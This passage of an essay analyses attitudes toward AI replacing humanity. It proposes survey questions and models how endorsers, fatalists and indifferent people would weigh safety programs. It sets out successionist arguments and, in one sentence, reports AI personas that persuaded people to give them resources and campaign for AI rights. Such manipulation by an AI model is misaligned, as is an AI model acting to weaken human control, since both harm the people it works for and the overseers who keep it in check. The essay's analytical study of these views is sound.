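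| They confine superintelligence or prevent it | Enslaved God, 1984, Reversion |

The Descendants and Conquerors scenarios both end with machines and no humans. In Conquerors, AI decides that we are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of us. In Descendants, it gives us a "graceful exit", and we are proud of it, as parents are of a child smarter than they are. Someone who wants Descendants and dreads Conquerors is a conditional endorser, but their answer to a question about "replacement" would not show the condition.

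But the description of Descendants includes people's approval. A reader who picks it may want machine successors, or may just prefer that humanity end happily if it has to end. A neutral version would describe what happens without saying how anyone feels about it.

The poll also lacks an attractive future in which humans carry on without superintelligence, cyborgs or uploaded minds. Egalitarian Utopia is peaceful, but it includes cyborgs and uploads and abolishes property. In the 1984 scenario, a surveillance state bans superintelligence research. In Reversion, people go back to living like the Amish. None of these options fits a woman who wants the world to go on roughly as it is, with better medicine. If she picks Descendants because she can't stand the alternatives, she is comparing *R* with a poor version of *H*, and might still prefer a good human future to any machine one.

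Knowing someone's favorite also doesn't show how they rank the other eleven futures. Two people may both choose Egalitarian Utopia while one ranks Descendants second and the other ranks it last. Asking them to choose between Descendants and a pleasant human future would show the difference.

### The crowded midpoint

Pollsters often ask for a single rating from bad to good. On a scale from −3 to 3, an indifferent person, who sees nothing good or bad in replacement, will answer 0. So will an ambivalent person, who is thrilled by the idea of wiser minds and heartbroken at the idea of a world without children. The psychologist Kalman Kaplan described this problem in 1972 and proposed splitting the scale, so that people rate the good and the bad separately.

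Polls about AI in general have a similar middle group. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. The other 28% may have no feelings about AI, strong feelings in both directions, or no idea what to think.

Once people have rated the good and the bad separately, a formula known as the Griffin index can measure their ambivalence. Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin presented it in a 1995 chapter with the apt title *Let's Not Be Indifferent about (Attitudinal) Ambivalence*. If *P* is the rating of the good and *N* the rating of the bad, each from 0 to 3, then

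*A* = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|.

The first term is the average of the two ratings. The second subtracts the gap between them, because a person who leans heavily to one side isn't very torn. Someone who answers 0 to both questions gets *A* = 0 − 0 = 0, and someone who answers 3 to both gets *A* = 3 − 0 = 3.

| Ratings | *P* | *N* | Net rating, *P* − *N* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing good, nothing bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
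| Much good, much bad | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Much good, a little bad | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Much good, nothing bad | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Nothing good, much bad | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1.5 |

The index separates the first two rows, which the net rating can't do, but it gives the third row the same score as the first, even though the person in the third row clearly leans toward replacement. When *P* is larger than *N*, the formula simplifies to (3*N* − *P*)/2, which is zero when the good is rated three times as high as the bad. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean indifference, and researchers should publish both ratings with the index.

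The index might also misclassify Ana, who thinks a machine future would be exactly as good as a human one. She might rate the good in replacement at 3, because the machines would have wonderful lives, and the bad at 3, because so many wonderful human lives would never happen. The index would then class her as highly ambivalent, although she has calmly weighed the two sides and found them equal. The small-improvement test would help, since adding one pleasant afternoon for the machines should lead Ana to favor replacement but probably wouldn't sway someone who is torn.

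Letting people tick several feelings is a simpler way to allow for mixed attitudes. YouGov (2026) did this when it asked 1,099 American adults how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These add up to 139%, so at least nearly a fifth of respondents must have ticked two or more of the three. All three are wary feelings, but "curious" was also on the list, and someone who ticked both "curious" and "concerned" might be ambivalent. Counting such people would require figures for the combinations, and ticks still don't show how strong each feeling is.

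### Reasoning extracted from podcasts

Researchers can also study what people have already said. For *Why They Disagree*, Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak used language models to analyze the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often talk about AI for hours. The paper's first version covers 408 speakers across 463 episodes up to April 2025. A revision adds more episodes and a catalog of the arguments.

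One model divides each transcript into topics. Two others separately summarize what each guest says about AI's risks and effects, and the first model combines their summaries. The two models then break each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them, and the first model compares the results and settles on a final version. Each premise is marked as factual, predictive, causal, definitional or moral, and as stated or implied. Finally, the models label each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

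Two people independently checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the chains (98%) without reservation. The three models assigned the same attitude label less often, in 81% of cases in the first version. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than a human check, since all three could make the same mistake.

The argument that AI becomes a successor species appears seven times in the catalog, from six speakers. It is the most common of the pessimistic arguments about whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor, which appear sixteen times in total. Two more speakers argue that the long-term future belongs to machines because machines can hibernate and repair themselves, while humans are fragile. The catalog lists this argument as pessimistic too. Four other speakers start from much the same facts but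 conclude that machines can carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth "even if biological humans die", and the catalog lists their argument as optimistic.

The labels can't separate the three stances, though they may correctly describe how gloomy or cheerful each speaker sounded. The optimists in the debate about extinction include Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the extinction scenarios implausible. Like Tegmark's techno-skeptics, he is calm because of what he expects to happen. The optimists also include a speaker who argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pathogen, since AI would probably let the universe go on doing something interesting. That speaker ranks replacement above a dead planet, as many people would, but the argument doesn't show how he or she ranks it against a human future.

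The pessimists could include both fatalists and campaigners. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence is impossible, and that a pause would be necessary but a global one isn't feasible. These premises are close to fatalism, but the chain doesn't record whether he has given up, and his public warnings about AI suggest that he hasn't. An indifferent speaker would probably be labeled neutral, if the models found a conclusion to label. The researchers then compared only optimists with pessimists, so their analysis of disagreements would have left out indifferent speakers.

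The five types of premise are more promising than the labels because they separate what speakers expect, expressed in forecasts and causal claims, from how they evaluate it, expressed in moral premises. But speakers rarely state their moral premises. In the first version, more than 90% of these were implied, so the models supplied premises that would make the speaker coherent. For Yampolskiy, they supplied "Humanity being destroyed is bad" with a confidence of 100, which is surely correct. But a model that added the same premise to Sutton's four steps would misclassify him as dreading succession, when he is proud of it.

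This also weakens the finding that optimists and pessimists hardly disagree about values. In the first version, only 1.2% of the disagreements about extinction started from moral premises. In the revision, 11.1% did, perhaps partly because the category there also covers judgments such as whether concern about extinction is legitimate. If models tend to attribute the usual values to every speaker, they will find little disagreement about values. A coder interested in stances could instead mark a value as "not stated" unless the speaker expresses it, as in the procedure for single quotations.

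### A proposed set of questions

The following five questions are an untested proposal. Before answering, respondents would read that "replacement" means AI systems have taken over and no biological humans are left. A random half could instead read that humans live on but AI makes all the important decisions. Comparing the two groups would show how much the answers depend on the kind of replacement.

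1. How likely is replacement within five hundred years if governments and companies try hard to prevent it? How likely is it if they don't try? (0–100% for each.)
2. Imagine two peaceful futures five hundred years from now. In one, humans live well. In the other, people have gradually chosen to stop having children, and AI systems have taken their place. Which would you rather happen? (The human future; the AI future; they are equally good; I don't care which; I can't decide.) Would your answer change if the AI systems had no feelings?
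3. How much would be good about the AI future? How much would be bad? (0–3 for each.)
4. How much does it matter to you which future happens? (0, not at all, to 4, extremely.)
5. Would you give up one evening a month to make replacement less likely? If not, what is your main reason? (Nothing would work; I don't want to prevent it; I don't mind which future happens; it won't happen anyway; I have more important things to do.)

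The first question asks for *a* and *b* from the leaking boat example, so it measures whether a person thinks replacement is controllable as well as likely. The second includes a condition that matters to many endorsers and leaves out violence, which nearly everyone would object to. The last is a less extreme version of the button tests, with a small sacrifice added.

| Attitude | 1. Likelihood with and without effort | 2. Preferred future | 3. Good and bad | 4. How much it matters | 5. Reason for not helping |
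|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Any | AI | More good than bad | Usually high | Doesn't want to prevent it |
| Fatalism, with regret | Both close to 100% | Human | More bad than good | Often high | Nothing would work |
| Indifference, equal value | Any | Equally good | About equal | Low | Doesn't mind which happens |
| Indifference, lack of care | Any | Doesn't care | Any | Close to 0 | Doesn't mind, or has more important things to do |
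| Ambivalence | Any | Can't decide | Both high | Often high | Varies |
| Disbelief | Both close to 0% | Any | Any | Any | It won't happen anyway |

Some respondents will give conflicting answers. A man might say that effort would lower the chance of replacement from 80% to 40%, then say he won't help because nothing would work. He may mean only that nothing *he* could do would work. That belief falls short of fatalism, as does Musk's remark that no individual could halt the race.

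Fatalists who have talked themselves into liking what they expect would look like endorsers on the second question. To detect this, the pollster could, before that question, ask a random half of the respondents to suppose that replacement would be easy to prevent. If far fewer people in that half chose the AI future, some of the apparent endorsement in the other half was probably resignation.

Answering the questions may also give people opinions they didn't have before. Clearer Thinking, an organization that runs studies and online tools about reasoning, asked people how concerned they were about AI overall, showed them descriptions of sixteen possible problems, and then asked about their overall concern again. A pollster could ask the fourth question at the beginning and the end in the same way. If the second answers are much higher, the first are probably better evidence of how much people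 care in ordinary life.

Careless answers can greatly inflate the apparent support for a rare view. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 1,000 really prefer the AI future, and another 50 click at random without reading. If the second question has five possible answers, about ten of the 50 will choose the AI future by chance, making up a third of its apparent endorsers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters, adjusted its results partly according to whether respondents had passed attention checks. A survey about preferring the end of humanity would need such checks even more, and some allowance for people who say yes as a joke.

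## What each stance implies for safety effort

The proposed survey ends by asking whether people would give up one evening a month to make replacement less likely. One person's evening can hardly change the odds, so it is easier to put numbers on a larger safety effort, meaning work or policy that aims to prevent AI from harming or replacing humans, or to make the result better. Suppose a government offers to fund research and treaties that would keep humans in charge, and to pay for them with a small tax. A person's reason to support the program is roughly

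*w* × (*H* − *R*) × *d* − *c*.

This is the earlier formula with the cost moved to the other side. Concern (*w*) now runs from 0 to 1, and *d* is still the reduction in the chance of replacement. The numbers are invented for illustration. Everyone below values a human future at 100 and would pay a tax worth 1.

| Person | *w* | *H* − *R* | *d* | Reason to support the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
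| Opponent of replacement | 0.5 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0.1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Endorser | 0.5 | 100 − 160 = −60 | 0.1 | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| Fatalist, with regret | 0.5 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Ana, who finds the futures equally good | 0.5 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0.1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Ben, who doesn't care | 0 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0.1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Four of the five would vote against the program, but three of them object only to the tax. If the program were free, the fatalist, Ana and Ben would have no reason to vote either way, while the endorser would still value it at −3. If it came with a side benefit worth 2, such as better protection against hackers, those three would vote for it and the endorser still wouldn't.

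The formula leaves out reasons unrelated to results. An endorser may vote for the program because she objects to imposing successors on other people, and a fatalist may vote for it because he would be ashamed not to.

### Good successors and worthless ones

So far *R* has stood for replacement in general, but a person may value some successors much more than others. Suppose there are two kinds. A good successor is conscious and lives well, while a worthless one feels nothing and does nothing anyone would care about. Suppose everyone agrees that if replacement comes, the successor has a 25% chance of being good.

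The endorser was thinking of good successors when she put *R* at 160. If she gives worthless successors a value of zero, the expected value of replacement is only a quarter of 160, or 40. Her reason to support the program is now 0.5 × (100 − 40) × 0.1 − 1 = 2. She now supports the program she had opposed, though her values haven't changed.

A second program might try to improve the successors without changing the chance of replacement, for example by finding out which machines are conscious. If it costs the same and moves ten percentage points of probability from worthless successors to good ones, it is worth 0.5 × 160 × 0.1 − 1 = 7 to the endorser.

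| Person | Value of a good successor | Value of a worthless one | Keeping humans in charge | Improving the successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of replacement | 80 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional endorser | 160 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Unconditional endorser | 160 | 160 | −4 | −1 |
| Fatalist, with regret | 80 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Ana | 100 | 0 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Ben | 80 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The conditional endorser's support for keeping humans in charge depends on the 25%. On the values alone, she breaks even when the chance of a good successor is 62.5%, because 62.5% of 160 is 100. Above that figure, she would oppose the program even if it cost nothing. Faggella, who wants to wait for a worthy successor, is presumably well below his own threshold. Page opposed restraint because he was almost certain that free digital minds would turn out well, so he would be above his. They could have the same values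 and still disagree about nearly every safety policy.

The fatalist's *d* is zero only for efforts to prevent replacement, so he may still try to influence what kind of replacement happens.

But he has to believe his influence is likely enough to last. In *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written discussion from March 2025, one participant worried that improvements to values and institutions are likely to fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. Another replied that some values or institutions may become locked in this century, for instance if advanced AI enforces them or keeps rulers alive indefinitely. If the fatalist thinks the second program's effects have an even chance of fading, its benefit to him falls from 4 to 2, which still exceeds the tax. If he thinks the chance is 90%, the benefit falls to 0.4 and he should keep his money.

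An opponent of replacement may also distrust the second program because improving successors would make replacement easier to accept, which could weaken resistance to it. That would matter a lot to someone who prefers a human future to even a good successor, but not to the fatalist, who thinks resistance is useless.

### Four kinds of work

The symposium was part of *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. Users voted on whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) invited them to explain their votes.

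"Our extinction" there meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so "we" would survive even if AI killed every human and then built a civilization. One voter therefore classed most work on AI risk as improving futures in which "we" survive, and a reader asked whether he had voted the wrong way by mistake. To prevent this confusion, another participant listed four activities: securing any future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-controlled futures better.

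| Activity | Unconditional endorser | Conditional endorser | Fatalist, with regret | Indifferent, equal value | Indifferent, lack of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing any future at all | Supports | Supports | Supports, if something else could end everything first | Supports | Ignores |
| Making human futures more likely | Opposes | Supports delay, opposes a permanent ban | Ignores | Ignores, unless the likely successors are worse than we are | Ignores |
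| Improving human futures | Supports weakly | Supports weakly | Supports, for the time that is left | Supports | Ignores, beyond his own lifetime |
| Improving AI-led futures | Ignores | Supports strongly | Supports | Supports | Ignores |

Endorsers have a strong reason to prevent catastrophes such as nuclear war, because humans have to survive long enough to build the machines that endorsers hope will replace them. A fatalist who is literally certain that AI will replace us must also be certain that no war or plague will wipe us out first, so he should see no need for work to prevent one. A fatalist who worries about nuclear war believes only that AI will replace us unless something worse happens, which is probably what most fatalists mean.

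People who endorse AI replacing humans only weakly support improving human futures, because they hope those futures will be short or never happen. If replacement never comes, they would still prefer a good human future to a bad one.

Only work to make human futures more likely meets real opposition, but that work is what many people mean by "AI safety". An endorser who says she is against safety work may be thinking only of that kind.

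Another participant in the debate pointed out that real projects often serve more than one of these aims. Research on giving AI systems good values could help humans keep control, and could also make the systems kinder if humans lose it. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes value alignment, rights for AI systems and rules for the use of space among the ways to improve the future. An opponent of replacement and a conditional endorser could fund the same alignment project while hoping for different results.

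Few people want to work on improving AI-led futures. One symposium participant called the interest in getting a somewhat better future out of an AI that kills us all "tiny", even counting interest that people might develop later. This is understandable, since most people who picture such a future want to prevent it. That leaves conditional endorsers and fatalists with the most reason to do this work.

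### What could change the fatalist's mind

The fatalist needs evidence that effort works. Describing the horrors of replacement won't help, because he thinks effort has zero effect on the chance of it, and multiplying zero by an *H* − *R* of 800 instead of 80 still gives zero. A lower forecast may not help either, since he could think replacement is less likely and still believe that effort can't change the odds. He can remain pessimistic and still find the program worth the tax. With his other numbers unchanged, he only has to think it would lower the chance of replacement by more than 2.5 percentage points.

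One participant in the symposium had changed their mind in roughly this way. In the early days, work on AI takeover seemed extremely speculative, and there were hardly any places to do it or donate to it outside two research institutes. The participant had been very skeptical that anyone could make progress, but said "I've been proved wrong". In their view, years of research and new organizations had made the problem tractable, and there were now dozens of great places to work or donate.

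A fatalist could fairly reply that this shows only that people can now work on the problem, not that their work will succeed. Better evidence would be a method of control that holds up when a capable AI tries to defeat it, or an agreement that rival countries keep even when they would gain by breaking it. Neither would prove that the next attempt will succeed, but either would make it hard to justify setting *d* at exactly zero.

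Fatalism can also help make itself true. Chin and colleagues, who count being able to set goals as part of control, list "giving up" after a first failure among the ways to lose it. So people who abandon the goal of staying in charge have already lost some control, whatever the machines do. Suppose a safety program works only if at least half the country supports it, and 60% would support it if they thought it could work. If a quarter of those supporters become fatalists, support falls to 45% and the program fails as the fatalists predicted, but only because so many of them thought it would.

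### What could change the endorser's mind

Arguments that usually help a cause can backfire with an endorser. Suppose a campaigner persuades the unconditional endorser that the future of humanity matters twice as much as she thought. Her *w* goes from 0.5 to 1, and her score for keeping humans in charge falls from −4 to −7. Convincing her that the program would be twice as effective has the same result. She opposes the program because of what she thinks it would achieve, so she would support it only if she changed how she values the two futures.

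Changing an endorser's mind calls for a moral argument. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that going extinct would betray the countless generations who struggled and made sacrifices to get us here. This may move someone who feels indebted to her ancestors. But an endorser can answer that our ancestors would also have objected to many things we rightly do, such as letting people leave the religion they were born into. If she thinks of machines as humanity's children, she may also think they would carry on what those generations began.

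An argument about who is entitled to decide may be more effective, because someone who endorses replacement can accept it without giving up her view of which future is better. If she comes to believe that replacement without nearly everyone's consent would be gravely wrong, she has a reason to support the safety program until people consent. Shiller already rules out force, so he accepts part of this argument.

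Facts, such as findings from neuroscience, may do more than moral argument to change a conditional endorser's vote. If she gave good successors a 90% chance, she would value replacement at 144, and her score for keeping humans in charge would be −3.2. If she then learned that the machines we are likely to build feel nothing, and cut the 90% to 25%, her score would rise to 2.

Kulveit warns that persuading someone of a moral view is weak evidence that the argument for it was sound. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o, a 2024 model, persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, apparently without having made much progress in moral philosophy. More capable systems will presumably be more persuasive, which will make successful persuasion even weaker evidence. The warning also applies to arguments against replacement.

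### What could change the indifferent person's mind

Ben doesn't care at all, so he needs a reason to. Some people who seem not to care are only numb. Torres, in the paper on extinction by superintelligence, describes how our ability to feel for victims shrinks as their number grows, and suggests breaking large numbers into smaller ones. A reader who feels nothing at "a million deaths" may feel something on reading "a hundred thousand deaths, plus a hundred thousand deaths" and so on up to a million. This could help someone who cares about others but can't take in the scale, but it would do little for Ben, who takes no interest in anything that happens after he dies.

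Ben does have a stake if replacement could come in his lifetime and might be violent. Torres also argues that knowing a catastrophe will end humanity would itself cause suffering, since people couldn't console each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Someone who is indifferent to humans being replaced in the year 2500 may still care about facing such a catastrophe.

The symposium includes a rough estimate of what such personal stakes are worth. US agencies value a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, lowering everyone's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 per person, or well over $1 trillion for the country. Other participants objected that officials use this figure to compare much smaller measures, and that governments spend far more per life on air travel safety than on preventing disease. They are probably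 right that nobody should take the trillion literally. But even at a tenth of the rate, each American would give up $1,000 worth of safety by ignoring the risk.

Personal stakes can also be a reason to oppose slowing AI down. One forum user argued that people who care only about those now alive should probably want advanced AI soon, because it may be their best chance of escaping old age. Suppose a one-year pause would lower Ben's chance of being killed by AI by two percentage points. He should oppose the pause if he is eighty and has a 6% chance of dying that year from something AI might otherwise have cured, but support it if he is thirty and that chance is 0.2%.

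Even then, Ben would support only what protects Ben. Delaying replacement by a century would suit him exactly as well as preventing it forever.

Ana already cares, so making the stakes vivid would increase her concern without changing her vote. She could change it if she learned that the machines we are likely to get would be less contented than she assumed.

### Whether neutralism and pro-extinctionism differ in practice

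The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some prominent people in AI feel "an indifference or even a preference" for a world in which AIs make most of the decisions. One man at a conference said that while others feared for humans, he worried "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", using "monkeys" to mean humans. Another was far more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Sun doesn't think such views are common in the labs, but she says they make it hard to move safety policy forward because people can't even agree that humans should stay in control.

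The man with the monkeys has a preference about whether humans stay in control. The other man may be indifferent to that, though he certainly cares about the future. Sun worries about both. Torres has argued in Truthdig that the difference between such people hardly matters, because extinction neutralism, the view that it doesn't much matter whether humans survive once posthumans exist, is "essentially indistinguishable" in practice from wanting humans gone. Torres's reasoning, which comes from Shiller, is that humans would use resources that their successors could put to better use, so the successors would have good reason to get rid of us, and a neutralist would have no reason to object.

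This is convincing as long as protecting humans requires posthumans to give something up. Suppose a hundred posthumans vote on whether to set aside land and energy for the remaining humans. Thirty-five value having humans around enough to make that sacrifice, twenty want humans gone, and forty-five are neutralists. The neutralists gain nothing from the humans' survival and would have to give up some energy, so they vote no. The proposal loses by 65 votes to 35, as it would if all forty-five wanted humans gone.

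Now suppose protection is free, perhaps because the humans live on a planet nobody else wants. The neutralists have no reason to vote, so they stay at home, and the proposal passes by 35 votes to 20. If they had been pro-extinctionists, it would still have lost by 65 to 35. The result is the same if protection is cheap and the 35 supporters offer to pay for it, because the neutralists have no reason to refuse and the pro-extinctionists do.

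Torres could reply that protecting humans always takes some resources, because even an unwanted planet contains atoms that a growing civilization could use. That may be true in the long run, but if protection takes few resources, a small group can provide them. Torres's own comparison of humans with white rhinos supports this. Most people never think about white rhinos, yet some are still alive because a minority pays for guards and the majority doesn't mind. The rhinos would be in much more danger if the majority wanted them dead.

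Neutralists and pro-extinctionists can also both oppose a violent takeover. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter, and Shiller would agree. So a program to stop AI from killing everyone could win support from neutralists and from many people who hope humanity will eventually die out. The two views differ most over a peaceful extinction that people could prevent with little sacrifice.

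### Losing possible allies

If neutralists would accept protections that demand little of them, safety advocates lose possible support by treating them as enemies. *Call for Abstracts* (Torres, 2025) invited papers on how to counter the "normative view" that AI or some other posthuman ought to replace our species in the coming decades. It cites Sutton's forecast that succession is inevitable and Thiel's hesitation as examples, but neither is a normative view. A campaigner who relied on this list would dismiss Sutton. Sutton might well refuse to help keep humans in charge, but he wants succession to go well, so he has reason to support work on improving AI-led futures.

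Torres loses a likely ally by counting Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on it, perhaps a permanent one, so the two would probably vote the same way on either policy.

In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), Critch argues that promoting enmity adds to the danger because it can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. He reasons that people who believe another group wants to destroy them stop looking for arrangements that would benefit both. He offers this as a plausible mechanism and doesn't measure it.

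His readers disagreed. One wrote that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies, and that no compromise with them is possible. Another replied that calling people evil because they estimate a risk differently repels many AI researchers who might otherwise change their minds. A third suggested condemning what people do without telling them what kind of person they are. This seems the best advice for dealing with fatalists and the indifferent, who may never have wanted what they are accused of wanting. It helps less with a committed endorser, who would accept the description.

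Sun thinks using "doomer" as an insult has kept impressionable young people out of safety work, though technical research seems less affected.

Mistaking an endorser for an ally can also do harm. Someone who would prefer that machines take over has a reason to let a program for keeping humans in charge fail, and would be in a good position to do so if she ran it. A safety organization therefore needs to know more about its director than about someone it asks to sign a petition.

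For the petition, it may be enough to ask whether people support the measure. Torres, Yudkowsky and Faggella might all sign a call for a five-year pause in building superintelligence. After five years, Faggella would want to know whether a worthy successor was ready, and Torres might want to make the pause permanent.
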